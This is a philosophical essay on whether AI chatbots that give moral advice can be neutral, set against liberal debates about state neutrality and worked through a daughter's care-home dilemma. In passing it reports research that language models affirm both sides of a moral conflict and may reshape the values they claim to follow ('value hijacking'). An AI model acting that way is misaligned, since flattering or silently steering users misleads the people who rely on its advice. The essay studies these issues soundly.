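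Van Nuenen concludes that the models' default style is "a portable alternative, not a neutral one". It is portable because the models respond in the same reassuring, hedged way to almost any problem, including how to split the rent. The style also seems to be partly optional. When he asked the models to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%, so they could be blunter than they usually were.

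The study has important limits. He chose low-cost models rather than the most advanced ones, and he warns that more capable models might behave differently. Counting words is also a crude method, since "communicate" counts towards staying even in a sentence about telling a friend the escape plan. But he also had people check 50 pairs of replies, and they judged the human reply more inclined towards leaving in 76% of them.

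The forum is also an extreme standard of comparison. Its voting system rewards certainty, and its commenters hear one side of the story and can't find out whether the person could afford to leave. Van Nuenen does not claim that the commenters' advice is better. The gap between 0.46 and 0.87 therefore shows that the two kinds of adviser differ, but not where a neutral adviser would fall. The evidence that the models lean towards staying comes from their own suggestions, such as couples counselling, and doesn't depend on the comparison with Reddit.

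### Following the user's values

An adviser that works from the user's values appears to avoid the problem of counting views, because it needs only the user's. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, contrasts advisers with a built-in doctrine, such as Calvinism or utilitarianism, with personalised advisers that learn what each user cares about. He claims that the personalised kind can have a "qualified" neutrality, since it need not start from any particular moral theory. Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor has a similar appeal because it takes its principles from the user.

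However, a person's values can conflict. The woman may say that family comes first, which favours staying, but for three years she has missed family occasions to work, which suggests that her career matters more to her. She may also want to become someone who doesn't make decisions out of guilt, and that person might stay or leave. The adviser has to decide which of these to treat as her values.

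Lang proposes that the adviser build one model of the user as they are and another of the person they aspire to be, and give advice that moves the user closer to that person. In his example, a traveller asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser, which has learned that the traveller aspires to be a vegetarian, advises against it. The traveller replies that they do not want to be a vegetarian. The adviser may have misunderstood the traveller from the start, the traveller may have changed, or the traveller may want the meat and be making excuses.

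The traveller might use the same words in all three cases, but each explanation calls for a different reply. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser will fail users who have changed if it holds them to their original values, but it will help people talk themselves out of their own ideals if it accepts every revision. Lang suggests that the adviser should reason through the change with the user, and ask for more justification when the change is sudden, large and poorly explained.

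This is sensible, but it is not neutral between views of how people should change. Someone who converted to a religion in one night would have to explain more than someone who drifted away from religion over ten years, and might well reply that real conversions are sudden. Lang accepts that personalised advisers "cannot afford to be theory-neutral" about what values are and how they change. He also rejects letting users supply their own theory of value change, because they might later revise that theory too. The adviser would then have to use the old theory to approve the new one, and doing so would remove the old theory's authority to justify the approval.

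Another danger, which Lang calls value hijacking, is that the adviser shapes the values it is supposed to follow. If a chatbot that has read years of the woman's messages tells her that she has always cared more about her career than her family, she may believe it and start to live accordingly. The description would then become true because the chatbot gave it. The chatbot could be completely neutral in aim and still move her towards the own-life view. Lang thinks users who take an active part in the reasoning will be safer, which is plausible, but he did not test this on users.

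Knowing someone's values may not be enough to determine the advice, either. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and then chose between three AI advisers in eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user could go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For people who ranked caring for others above achievement, the questionnaire scores favoured the party. One adviser recommended the party because being there would show that the user cared. Another recommended it because going would strengthen the user's reputation. The third recommended staying home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

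The same value could therefore support either answer. An adviser told to reason from the user's concern for others would still have needed another basis for deciding about the party.

Participants most often chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option, picking it 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that matched both their reasons and their option 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their option 29% of the time. Two of the three advisers recommended the option that the scores favoured, and participants chose one of those two 60% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance. People may like to hear a case against their inclination from someone who shares their concerns.

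That explanation is uncertain, because the researchers inferred participants' favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking them what they would do. Some may have chosen the dissenting adviser because they agreed with it. The choices were also hypothetical, and the preference did not hold when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. Their choices then shifted towards the adviser that matched both, although no adviser was reliably preferred. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that following users' values means recommending whatever a value profile predicts.

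### What deference assumes about morality

Deferring to users can also involve a position in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, argue that anyone who designs an AI moral adviser inevitably builds in such a position. Moral realists think there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes, so an ideal adviser would work like a microscope and reveal facts that people had missed. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. They would see the adviser as more like an automated food critic, whose opinions may be sophisticated but are still a matter of taste.

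An adviser that treats the user's values as the final authority fits anti-realism better than realism. If realism is true, the woman could be wrong about what she owes her father, and an adviser that only applied her values would repeat her mistake. Klincewicz and Frank also see a problem for the adviser if anti-realism is true. If it takes its values from the people around it, it may only persuade them of what they already think, and it is unclear why anyone should build it.

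Klincewicz and Frank themselves offer part of a reply in a footnote, where they observe that realism does not favour Kant's ethics over utilitarianism and say much the same of anti-realism. An adviser could therefore take a side in metaethics and still be neutral between the duty view and the own-life view. In an earlier paper, *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) also argue that a machine that simulates how people make moral judgements is compatible with every metaethical position. They compare such a machine to a weather model, which turns inputs into predictions.

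Lang describes his adviser similarly. It would never tell the woman what she ought to do, only what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be. A realist and an anti-realist could agree that this prediction was accurate. But she asked what she should do, and if she takes the prediction as her answer, her own ideals have settled the question. Someone who believes that duties to parents come from God would deny that her ideals have the authority to settle it. So deference treats the woman the same whether she holds the duty view or the own-life view, but it is not neutral between all accounts of where moral authority comes from.

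If her father asked the same chatbot whether he should have to leave his home, it would start from his values too, and might well support his staying. Van Nuenen cites research by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which language models tended to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. Father and daughter would then each have an adviser on their side, much as the children in Montefiore's example would if their father helped them equally. But only the daughter will decide whether to take the job, and her father may never consult the chatbot.

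## Which kinds of neutrality do liberal philosophers defend, and which do their critics reject?

Raz's example of Uruguay comes from a long dispute about whether governments should be neutral. Liberal neutrality, the view that a state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, had many supporters in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2012, Patten reports, even liberal philosophers had nearly reached a consensus against it. Richard Arneson, one of its critics, explains its appeal in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) as an extension of religious tolerance. If the state should not take sides between churches, perhaps it should not take sides in any dispute about what makes a life good.

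Perfectionists, on the other side, think institutions may promote certain ways of living because those ways are good. Some of their best-known objections are to neutrality of effect, which few liberals still defend.

### What Rawls kept and what he gave up

In the fifth lecture of *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished several ideas of neutrality that people had confused. A procedure has procedural neutrality, in his terms, if one can justify it without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality, consistency and giving each side an equal chance to put its case. Rawls said that his own theory was not neutral in this sense, because its principles of justice express much more than these thin values.

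Neutrality of aim concerns what institutions and policies are for. Rawls listed three versions.

| What the state must do | Rawls's verdict |
|---|---|
| Give everyone an equal opportunity to pursue any conception of the good they freely hold | Acceptable only if it leaves out conceptions that violate the principles of justice |
| Do nothing intended to favour one view over another, or to give its followers more help | Accepted |
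| Do nothing that makes people more likely to adopt one view, unless it cancels or compensates for the effect | Rejected as impracticable |

The third version is neutrality of effect. Rawls thought that any just constitution would influence which views lasted and won followers, and that it was futile to try to counteract this influence or even to find out how deep it went. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals will die out in a free society, even if nobody intends it. Rawls accepted that some ways of life that disappear are valuable, and agreed with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that no society can have room for them all. But he denied that their disappearance was unjust if they had competed under fair conditions.

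Rawls's treatment of schooling shows how much state influence on people's values he was prepared to accept. Even when a religious group wants to live apart from the modern world, he would require its children to learn that they have a right to leave the religion and that leaving is not a crime. He admitted that this lesson might lead some children to value independence more generally, an effect the state would not intend and their parents might regret.

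Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, called neutrality of effect "consequential" and neutrality of justification "justificatory". Raz had interpreted Rawls as wanting consequential neutrality. Kymlicka replied that this interpretation could not be right, because Rawls's own principles have unequal effects. For example, free speech and free association let people compare ways of life and abandon the ones they find dull. Giving everyone a fair share of resources also makes life harder for people whose plans are expensive.

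### Equal treatment

Patten thinks both of these standards are flawed. Neutrality of intentions, his term for neutrality of aim and justification together, is too easy to satisfy. Legislators might have no opinion about whether any religion is true, but establish the majority's church because they expect this to make citizens respect the law. They would meet the standard, since their aim is public order and they have not judged any religion better than another. Yet establishing an official church is a clear case of taking sides. Neutrality of effect is too hard to satisfy, since hardly any policy meets it and even the basic liberties do not.

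Patten's alternative is neutrality of treatment, which requires the state's policies to be equally accommodating of rival conceptions of the good. It compares what the state does for or against each conception, regardless of the effects. If the state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25%, it treats the two ways of life unequally, whatever its reasons and even if nobody changes their way of life as a result. In another of his examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. The policy helps the softball players far more, because the cricketers still cannot raise a team, but it gives both groups the same right to the field.

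Patten describes three ways for a state to treat people equally, and each has a counterpart in proposals for neutral advice. The state can stay out of a matter and apply the same general rules to everyone, much as a chatbot does if it leaves every moral decision to the user. It can provide things that are useful to people with almost any view of life, such as a fire brigade that protects a synagogue like any other building. A chatbot that gives only facts tries to do something similar. Or the state can help each group in its own way, with a skateboard park for some and a swimming pool for others, as a chatbot does when it gives each of two answers half of its reply.

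Neutrality of treatment requires a way to measure inputs without looking at their results. Money can be measured this way. A philanthropist can give two projects equal sums, or give each the sum that would make them equally successful, and the amounts will usually differ. Advice has no such obvious unit, since an adviser can describe two sides at equal length and still favour one.

DeVries (2020) raises a more basic objection. States cannot avoid helping some ways of life more than others, and DeVries argues that attempts to even this out, whether in resources or in welfare, fail to respect citizens as moral equals. DeVries does accept a form of neutrality based on lotteries, under more limited conditions. A chatbot that chose at random which option to describe first would be using such a lottery, though only for the order of its reply.

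More than one of these standards can count as real neutrality. Tahzib (2019) treats a policy's consequences, its justification and the intentions behind it as dimensions of neutrality. *Neutrality, Political*, a short survey of the subject, suggests that the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact must reflect the deeper values that people use to justify neutrality. For a chatbot, neutrality of aim answers the worry that its makers will push their own morality, but somebody has to measure its effects if the worry is that users' opinions will drift in one direction.

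### Raz's two targets

Raz criticised neutrality of effect and neutrality of justification in separate chapters of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In Chapter 5, he applies Montefiore's standard of equal help or hindrance to governments. That standard depends on a baseline, as the Uruguay example showed.

Raz titles one section of this chapter "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". The word "strict" matters because he also says that neutrality comes in degrees. A government that cannot help two ways of life equally may still come closer to doing so than another government.

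Raz also distinguished narrow from comprehensive neutrality. A country that is narrowly neutral in a war might keep selling grain to both sides as it did in peacetime, and be even-handed only about things they want because of the war, such as shells. Comprehensive neutrality would cover the grain too, if it affected who won. Raz thought a state could not be narrowly neutral between rival ways of life, because everything people do and own can bear on how well they live.

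Chapter 6 is about what Raz called the exclusion of ideals, a rule that governments must never act on the ground that one conception of the good is better than another. Raz objected that people want to achieve their goals only if those goals are worthwhile. The woman may want to keep her father at home because she thinks he will be happier there. If he would actually be miserable, she would not thank anyone for helping her. Patten replies that good things rarely improve people's lives unless they value them, so letting people pursue what they already value is normally the best way to promote their well-being. This is plausible as a general policy, but it allows for exceptions, such as when someone would soon come to value something better.

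### Autonomy and valuable options

Raz's positive argument starts from autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life, which many liberals give as their reason for wanting neutrality. He imagines a man trapped for life in a pit, with enough food to survive. The man can choose when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but these choices are too trivial to make his life his own. In a second example, a woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that is always hunting her. Her choices are all important, but they are all about staying alive. So autonomy requires an adequate range of options, and for Raz these must be valuable, since choosing well between two wicked ways of life does not make either good.

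Some options, such as a legal marriage or a career in opera, cannot exist without social support. Raz concluded that a state that cares about autonomy may, and sometimes must, help keep valuable options available. Steven Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, credits him with showing that a liberal can be a perfectionist. Raz favoured mild measures, such as honouring artists, lending money to people who start community centres, and taxing hunting more heavily than other pastimes. He did not want the police to enforce good living.

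In one liberal reply, Kymlicka suggested that the state could give tax credits to citizens who support the parts of the culture they think worthwhile. This would maintain plenty of options without requiring officials to rank them. Patten argues that large liberal societies already offer thousands of options, far more than autonomy requires. He quotes a later essay in which Raz himself thought that just about every society had enough, although many shut out foreigners, the poor, people of colour and people with disapproved-of sexual orientations. Patten's remedy for this exclusion is equal access, which a neutral state can provide.

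Patten also objects on grounds of fairness. Suppose a town builds an expensive lacrosse stadium from general taxes and provides nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who dislike lacrosse are then paying for other people's enjoyment. A perfectionist might answer that a better pastime, such as opera, would benefit the people paying for it once they had learned to like it. But some of them never will, and they will still pay the tax. If their friends take up opera, their own pastime may also become more expensive and less lively.

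In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong argues that perfectionist policies are usually paternalistic, even when they place little burden on anyone. A government that subsidises opera because opera is good for people assumes that they would not use their money and freedom well enough on their own. Quong thinks this treats adults disrespectfully, even though the government threatens no one.

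### Where other critics differ from Raz

George Sher, in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), argued that governments have no more reason than private people to avoid promoting the good. He also thought that non-rational influence could lead to autonomous choices. Someone who first goes to concerts only because a subsidy has made the tickets cheap may come to love the music, and will then be going for a good reason. People acquire many of their other tastes from parents and advertisers, so withholding the subsidy would not make anyone's tastes more rational. Patten agrees that no type of reason is forbidden in principle, but says Sher is too optimistic about how many people such incentives would win over.

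Arneson tried to remove the complaint about fairness by imagining a state that spends a windfall on opera, at no cost to taxpayers. Patten answers that people who love musicals could still lose out. If opera drew away part of the audience for musicals, tickets might become more expensive and the shows worse. He concedes that the unfairness might be slight enough to ignore if the subsidy saved opera from vanishing. For Patten, neutrality is a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh, so his disagreement with moderate perfectionists is fairly small.

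Wall's position is the most useful for thinking about advisers. In *Neutrality for Perfectionists* (2010), he argued that a perfectionist state should itself be neutral between ways of life that reason cannot rank, if both suit the society and have followers there. It could still discourage ways of life that were plainly worse. In the care home case, an adviser who believed in promoting the good could still have a reason to be neutral between the duty view and the own-life view, provided that neither was better. A convinced supporter of either view would say that theirs was better.

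Critics also ask why disagreement should keep the state out of questions about the good life when people disagree just as much about justice. Quong replies that reasonable citizens who argue about justice share some basic premises, such as that citizens are free and equal, and dispute what follows from them, whereas people who argue about the good life may have no premise in common. The care-home dispute could be of either kind. Two people may agree that the woman owes her father something and that she has a life of her own, and disagree only about how to weigh the two. But if one of them thinks God commands her to stay and the other does not believe in God, a neutral adviser will have much less common ground to start from.

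### From 70% to 55%

Suppose the woman is 70% inclined to keep her father at home. She asks the chatbot for help, and it describes keeping him at home and moving him to the care home with equal length, detail and warmth. After reading both descriptions, she is 55% inclined to keep him at home.

Her change of mind doesn't show much about whether the chatbot was neutral in aim. If its makers only wanted her to understand both options, it was neutral in aim, and it would have been just as neutral if she had ended at 20%. It would not have been neutral in aim if they had chosen equal accounts because they had noticed that this format made people like her more willing to use care homes, even though she would have read the same words.

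The chatbot was neutral in treatment, if length, detail and warmth are the right things to measure. But it moved her 15 percentage points towards the care home, so it was not neutral in effect when her starting view is the baseline.

The remaining baseline is the view she would hold if she were fully informed. Nobody knows what that view is, so the table takes four possible values for it and compares her distance from each before and after reading.

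| Inclination to keep him at home if fully informed | Distance before reading | Distance after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 points | 15 points |
| 55% | 15 points | 0 points |
| 70% | 0 points | 15 points |
| 80% | 10 points | 25 points |

By this baseline, the chatbot was neutral only if her informed view would have been 55%. It moved her closer to her informed view if that view is below 62.5%, the midpoint between 55% and 70%, and further from it if that view is higher. The two baselines for effect also conflict whenever more information would change her mind, because the first requires a reply that leaves her at 70% and the second requires one that moves her to her informed view.

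The informed baseline avoids protecting a view that rests on ignorance, but someone has to decide what full information includes. Her informed view may be 80% if the information includes a vivid picture of her father's first night in the care home, but 40% if it includes an equally vivid picture of her own exhaustion after five more years of caring for him. Someone who holds the duty view and someone who holds the own-life view could reasonably disagree about which of these pictures a well-informed person needs.

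Equal accounts may also shift readers' views in a predictable direction. A woman who already favours keeping her father at home has probably thought of most of the reasons for it, so the other account contains more that is new to her. Suppose equal accounts move every reader three-quarters of the way from their starting view to 50%, so that someone at 70% ends at 55% and someone at 30% ends at 45%. If 500 users start at each position, the average stays at 50%, but if 600 start at 70% and 400 at 30%, it falls from 54% to 51%. On this assumption, equal treatment favours the less popular answer. On Patten's sports field it favoured the more popular game, so equal treatment does not reliably help either the majority or the minority.

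A percentage also leaves out part of what neutrality of effect can mean. Patten, following Raz, says that a way of life can become more successful by attracting more followers or by becoming easier to live. The chatbot might leave the woman's opinion unchanged but include a link to the care home's application form and nothing about how to hire a carer. This would make the care home easier to arrange without making it more attractive.

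### What carries over from states to advisers

Much of the liberal case for state neutrality does not apply to the chatbot. States can force people to obey them, and most people cannot easily leave their country, whereas the woman chose to consult the chatbot and can ignore its reply or ask someone else. Patten objected to the lacrosse stadium because the town made people pay for it. If the chatbot recommends the care home and fails to persuade the woman, she has lost a few minutes. Quong's charge of disrespect is also weaker here, because the woman asked for help, and someone can answer a request for help without thinking the other person incapable of deciding.

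Rawls applied his case for restraint only to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice. Once those were settled, he was willing to let legislators protect a wilderness because of its beauty. His idea of public reason, explained in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), concerns the political relation between a government and its citizens, and leaves churches, universities and other associations free to argue from their own beliefs. Rawls would not object to a priest telling the woman to stay with her father. Kymlicka likewise wanted the state to be neutral partly so that people could judge ways of life among themselves rather than have officials do it. By these standards, a private company's chatbot could openly give advice based on the duty view. A chatbot run by a public hospital would be closer to the cases liberals had in mind, and Patten's argument would apply to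 it more directly.

Sher's comparison between governments and private individuals is a weaker objection to liberal neutrality than it looks. Patten answers that fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that does not apply to individuals in the same way. If Patten is right, anyone who wants a neutral chatbot has to explain why it should follow the rules for governments rather than those for individuals, such as friends.

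Part of the explanation may be that people can leave an adviser more easily than a country only if they can tell when they should. A tax on lacrosse is public, so its opponents can campaign against it, but nobody can tell from a single reply that a chatbot habitually mentions safety first. The woman may also know of no better adviser, or may be using whichever one came with her phone. This gives the makers a reason to tell users about any leaning they know of. It supports neutrality itself less directly, because a chatbot that announced its commitment to the duty view would have answered the complaint.

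How well the arguments about states apply to an AI adviser also depends on how people treat its advice. Raz argued that an order from a legitimate authority replaces some of a person's other reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. Advice normally leaves all the person's own reasons in place. But some users adopt a chatbot's "should" as their own standard without weighing it, and for them its advice works more like an order. The arguments about states then apply better, although the chatbot still cannot punish anyone for disobeying.

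The same differences weaken some of the arguments against neutrality. Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect because a constitution shapes a whole culture over generations, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different one. A company, however, can test different versions of a reply on its users. Raz's point that rival ways of life compete over everything is also weaker when the question is where one man should live, because many of the chatbot's other activities, such as fixing the woman's spreadsheet, have nothing to do with that question.

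Raz's argument from valuable options changes even more when applied to a chatbot. A state may have to choose between paying for opera and letting it disappear, but a chatbot can mention live-in care without having to keep it in existence. In a short reply, this may leave less room for something else, but the woman can ask for more. On Raz's account, adding an option she had not thought of also serves her autonomy, and the chatbot can do this for both answers. It could tell her that her employer might hold the job open for a year and that the care home takes residents for a trial month.

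Neutrality is harder for an adviser than for a state in one respect. A government can build roads and run courts while staying neutral about what makes a life good, but the woman has asked the chatbot about that very question. Raz's objection to excluding ideals is therefore stronger against a neutral adviser than against a neutral state, because she wants to do right by her father, and helping her act on her present inclination may not achieve that. If one answer really is better, an adviser that knows this and doesn't tell her has failed to give her what she asked for.

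However, the woman can read both accounts and then ask the chatbot which option it would choose and why. She gives up its neutrality only for herself, and nobody else has to hear the answer. A citizen can't do this with a government, because a government that stops being neutral does so for everyone, including people who never agreed to it.

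## Is neutrality itself a moral position?

The woman might ask the chatbot why it gave her two balanced accounts instead of telling her what to do. "Because it's your life" is a moral answer, and someone who puts family duty before personal choice could reject it. The stance claim is that every defence of neutral advice has this problem, because choosing to be neutral means taking a contestable moral position. One way to test this claim is to ask who would reject each main reason for neutrality.

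### Four reasons for neutrality and who rejects them

The most familiar reason for neutrality is autonomy. People should run their own lives, so an adviser should leave decisions to them. Traditional Confucian ethics ranks autonomy lower. It holds that the woman owes her father care because she is his daughter, whether or not she agreed to the duty. Sandel (1994), in a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, observes that religious duties and obligations of solidarity may bind people for reasons unrelated to choice. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* reports a related criticism of John Stuart Mill by the philosopher Charles Larmore, who holds that Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life but that Mill defended them by appealing to individuality, a controversial value.

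Another reason for neutrality is equal respect. An adviser that ranks one user's convictions below another's seems to treat the first user as inferior. But evangelical Christians may believe that they must warn people who are going wrong precisely because God values everyone equally. They would not think an adviser respected the woman by keeping quiet about a duty she was about to break.

Some people favour neutrality because they doubt that anyone knows the answers to moral questions. The Catholic Church rejects this scepticism, since it teaches that human reason can discover basic moral truths. Larmore thinks scepticism is a poor foundation even for liberals, because reasonable people disagree about it too (Young 2002, *Illusions of Difference?*). He also distinguishes reasonable disagreement from pluralism, the doctrine that there are many independent goods of equal value. A chatbot that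 tells the woman "both choices are equally good" has therefore taken a side against everyone who thinks one of them is wrong. Saying "thoughtful people disagree about this" avoids that mistake. The chatbot also doesn't have to tell her that the disagreement should make her less confident. Edenberg (2025) argues in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence* that political liberals have good reasons to take no position on whether it should.

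The last reason for neutrality is civil peace, since neutral institutions may let people with opposed convictions live together. The American abolitionists of the 1830s and 1840s called slavery a heinous sin and ranked ending it above keeping the peace. In the 1858 debates with Abraham Lincoln, which Sandel also discusses, Stephen Douglas wanted national policy to be neutral about slavery and each territory to decide for itself, because he thought that taking sides risked civil war. Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could consistently be indifferent to whether people voted for it.

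Each reason has serious opponents, but neutrality can rest on several reasons at once. A Catholic who rejects moral doubt may still want neutral public institutions for the sake of peace, and a Confucian may support them out of respect. Rawls called this kind of support an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same arrangement for different reasons. Such a consensus leaves neutrality with fewer opponents, but some people would still reject all four reasons.

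### A fighting creed

The philosopher Charles Taylor accepted that liberalism is itself a moral position and remained a liberal. His *The Politics of Recognition* criticises the idea that liberalism offers neutral ground where people of all cultures can meet. His example was the controversy over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, for which Iran's leader called for Rushdie's death in 1989. Liberals wanted to keep religion out of politics, but Taylor wrote that mainstream Islam does not separate the two the way Western liberals expect. Muslims disagree among themselves about this. He added that the separation of church and state grew out of Christianity, and that even the word "secular" was originally a Christian term.

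Taylor concluded that liberalism is "a fighting creed" that has to set limits, for instance by not tolerating incitement to assassination. He still found it awkward to tell people "this is how we do things here", because many of them are citizens who also belong to the culture that questions those limits. He later wrote in *How to Define Secularism* that the point of state neutrality is to avoid favouring any basic position, religious or not. The two statements are compatible, because a liberal state can owe its ideals to one tradition and still try to treat the people who live under it evenly.

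Alasdair MacIntyre raised a deeper challenge in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He argued that standards of good reasoning belong to traditions, and that there is no standpoint outside all traditions from which to judge them. Liberalism began as an attempt to escape tradition and, in his view, became another one. If he is right, a chatbot that offers to help the woman "weigh the pros and cons" has already adopted a particular way of reasoning. Someone in the Aristotelian tradition that MacIntyre favoured might begin by asking what a good daughter would do, rather than treating her tie to her father as one item on a list.

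MacIntyre still thought that traditions could be compared rationally. Members of a tradition can run into problems that they cannot solve by its own standards, and they may come to see that a rival tradition explains the failure better. His argument is a stronger objection to neutrality between whole traditions than to neutrality between two answers to one question, since two Aristotelians could disagree about the care home while agreeing completely about how to reason.

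### Larmore's minimal morality

Larmore admits that neutrality needs a moral basis and tries to make that basis as small as possible, reducing it to two norms. Under one of them, the norm of rational dialogue, people who disagree should retreat to the beliefs they still share. From there, they can either settle the dispute or find a solution that bypasses it. Suppose the woman and her brother disagree about what children owe their parents, but both believe that their father must be safe and that he should not move twice. They may be able to rule out some plans on that basis without agreeing about filial duty.

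This norm explains how to continue a conversation, but not why someone strong enough to get their own way should continue it. Larmore's answer is equal respect. People can think and act for reasons, and someone who forces them to obey without offering a justification they could accept fails to respect that capacity. Larmore (2005), in *Respect for Persons*, states that political liberalism must have this kind of moral grounding. He replies to critics who point to liberalism's origins that the idea of equal human dignity could be valid for everyone, even though it has its roots in particular religious and cultural traditions.

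That reply is sound, because a belief's history does not show that it is false, but the reply does not make equal respect uncontroversial. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* argues that people can reasonably disagree even about reciprocity, the commitment behind the liberal rule that power needs a justification others can accept. Larmore's norm is also mainly about force. A chatbot that recommends the care home forces nobody, so its makers would need a further argument that respect requires it to withhold a recommendation.

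### Raz on epistemic abstinence

Rawls offered his principles of justice as ones that citizens with different beliefs could all accept. He left open whether they were true, so that his theory would not rest on a claim to moral truth. Raz attacked this strategy in "Facing Diversity: The Case of Epistemic Abstinence" (1990). Epistemic abstinence means declining to claim that one's own principles are true, and Dumitru says in *La raison publique* that Raz's article introduced the phrase.

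Raz argued that nobody can recommend a theory of justice while abstaining in this way. Anyone who tells a society to adopt a theory is claiming that the theory is just, or at least that there are good reasons to adopt it. If the reason is that agreement brings stability, they are claiming that stability is worth having. Curco (2015) similarly objects that abstinence fails when applied to itself.

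Thomas Nagel had defended a different kind of restraint, in which claims people use to justify public power must meet a higher standard than beliefs they hold privately. As Althorpe explains, Raz and Brian Barry replied that this separates belief from truth incoherently, since to believe something is to take it to be true. Althorpe defends a version of abstinence that avoids the objection, in which people can be convinced that their beliefs are true and still lack good enough grounds to enforce them on others. Rawls compared his own restraint with criminal trials, in which courts may exclude illegally obtained evidence even when it would help to establish the truth. Sandel answers that this has drawbacks, and that someone has to judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

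Raz's argument works against a company that claims to take no moral position at all, even on whether its chatbot should take positions, because the company must think it has some reason for making the chatbot neutral. But the company could accept Raz's point and claim truth for only one principle, that an adviser should present both answers fairly. This would not commit it to any view about what daughters owe their fathers. Larmore is in a similar position, because he affirms that equal respect is right.

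### Why abstain only about the good?

A chatbot that refuses to say whether the woman should leave may still tell her that spending her father's savings on her own move would be unjust. It is then taking a position on what people owe one another while declining to take one on how to live. Critics of political liberalism have long asked what justifies treating these two questions differently.

Sandel gives a clear version of the critics' argument, which is called the asymmetry objection. Political liberals want the state to be neutral about the good life because reasonable people disagree about it. But people also disagree about questions of justice, such as taxes, immigration and capital punishment. Some of these disputes are only about how to apply a shared principle, such as free speech, but others are about the principles themselves. For example, Rawls thought inequalities were unjust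 unless they benefited the worst-off, while libertarians think the state has no right to redistribute wealth at all. Rawls could reply that the libertarian view would not survive careful reflection. Sandel answers that careful reflection might also settle some disputes about the good life, in which case the state would have no reason to be neutral about those either.

Quong's answer, that disputes about justice start from shared premises, relies on a distinction between two kinds of disagreement. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (Fowler and Stemplowska, 2014) describes his example of a foundational disagreement, in which the two sides share no premise that could settle the dispute. Mike thinks recreational drug use is unjust because of God's word, while Sara, an atheist, thinks actions can be wrong only if they affect other people.

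Sara also disagrees with Tony, who thinks the government may not force the Catholic Church to ordain women. She appeals to equality of opportunity, and he appeals to religious freedom. Each accepts that the other's value matters, so their disagreement is justificatory. Quong thinks people who lose a fair vote on a justificatory disagreement can reasonably accept the result, because the winners relied on values the losers share. He defines reasonable citizens as people committed to freedom, equality and fair cooperation, so their disagreements about justice are always justificatory. Their disagreements about the good life are nearly always foundational.

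Fowler and Stemplowska reply that Quong has to say how much people must share for their disagreement to count as justificatory. Suppose Alice thinks privacy at work is an important value, and Rob thinks it has no value. If people must accept every value the other side raises, Alice and Rob's dispute does not qualify, and neither will many ordinary disputes about justice. If they only have to share basic values such as freedom and equality, Rob may lose a vote because of a value he rejects. In that case, people who share the basic values but disagree about the good life could also settle their disputes by voting. Billingham argues that, by defining "reasonable citizens" differently, liberal perfectionists can claim to justify their policies to all reasonable citizens just as well as Quong can.

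These objections make it doubtful that Quong's distinction matches the one between justice and the good life. It may still be useful to an adviser that sets the second distinction aside and looks at the particular dispute. The woman and her brother may both want to share the cost of care fairly, but disagree about whether that means paying equal amounts or paying in proportion to income. A chatbot could use premises they both accept to work out what each would pay under either rule and why each rule might seem fair. If the brother thought God had assigned the whole duty to daughters, the chatbot would have far fewer shared premises to use.

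### When neutrality protects existing arrangements

Cass Sunstein's article "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) concerns the starting point from which people judge neutrality. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. Sunstein argued that the Court treated the existing rules of property and contract as part of nature, so leaving them alone seemed neutral, while changing them to help workers seemed like taking sides. But judges and legislatures had made those rules too, and the rules helped determine how much bargaining power a baker had.

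In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Bernstein challenges this account of what the judges thought, and Sunstein has conceded that his article was not a work of legal history. But the general point does not depend on the history. In *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein develops it into a criticism of any neutrality that takes the status quo as its baseline, though he still wants governments to be impartial.

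In the care-home case, the woman looks after her father and her brother does not. If she asks, "Should I leave him?", she takes this arrangement as the baseline, so her going abroad seems to need a justification while her brother's inaction does not. A chatbot that accepts her question and presents both sides evenly would leave that baseline in place. It could also ask who should be caring for her father, which would show that her brother has a choice to make too. But that question also has a baseline, because it assumes that someone in the family should provide the care. The chatbot can point out a baseline and offer another, but it cannot advise her without using one.

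### Impartial between teams, committed to the game

These arguments support the stance claim. Every defence of neutrality relies on some value that a serious moral view rejects or ranks lower. It is less clear how much follows from this.

An adviser can be neutral between first-order views, such as the duty view and the own-life view, without being neutral about whether advisers should be neutral. Similarly, a football referee can be impartial between two teams and still be committed to football. Some people think a good adviser takes sides, and a neutral adviser has already rejected their view. The stance claim therefore implies the general claim that no adviser can be neutral between all values at once, but not the local claim, because neither the duty view nor the own-life view has to include an opinion about how advisers should behave.

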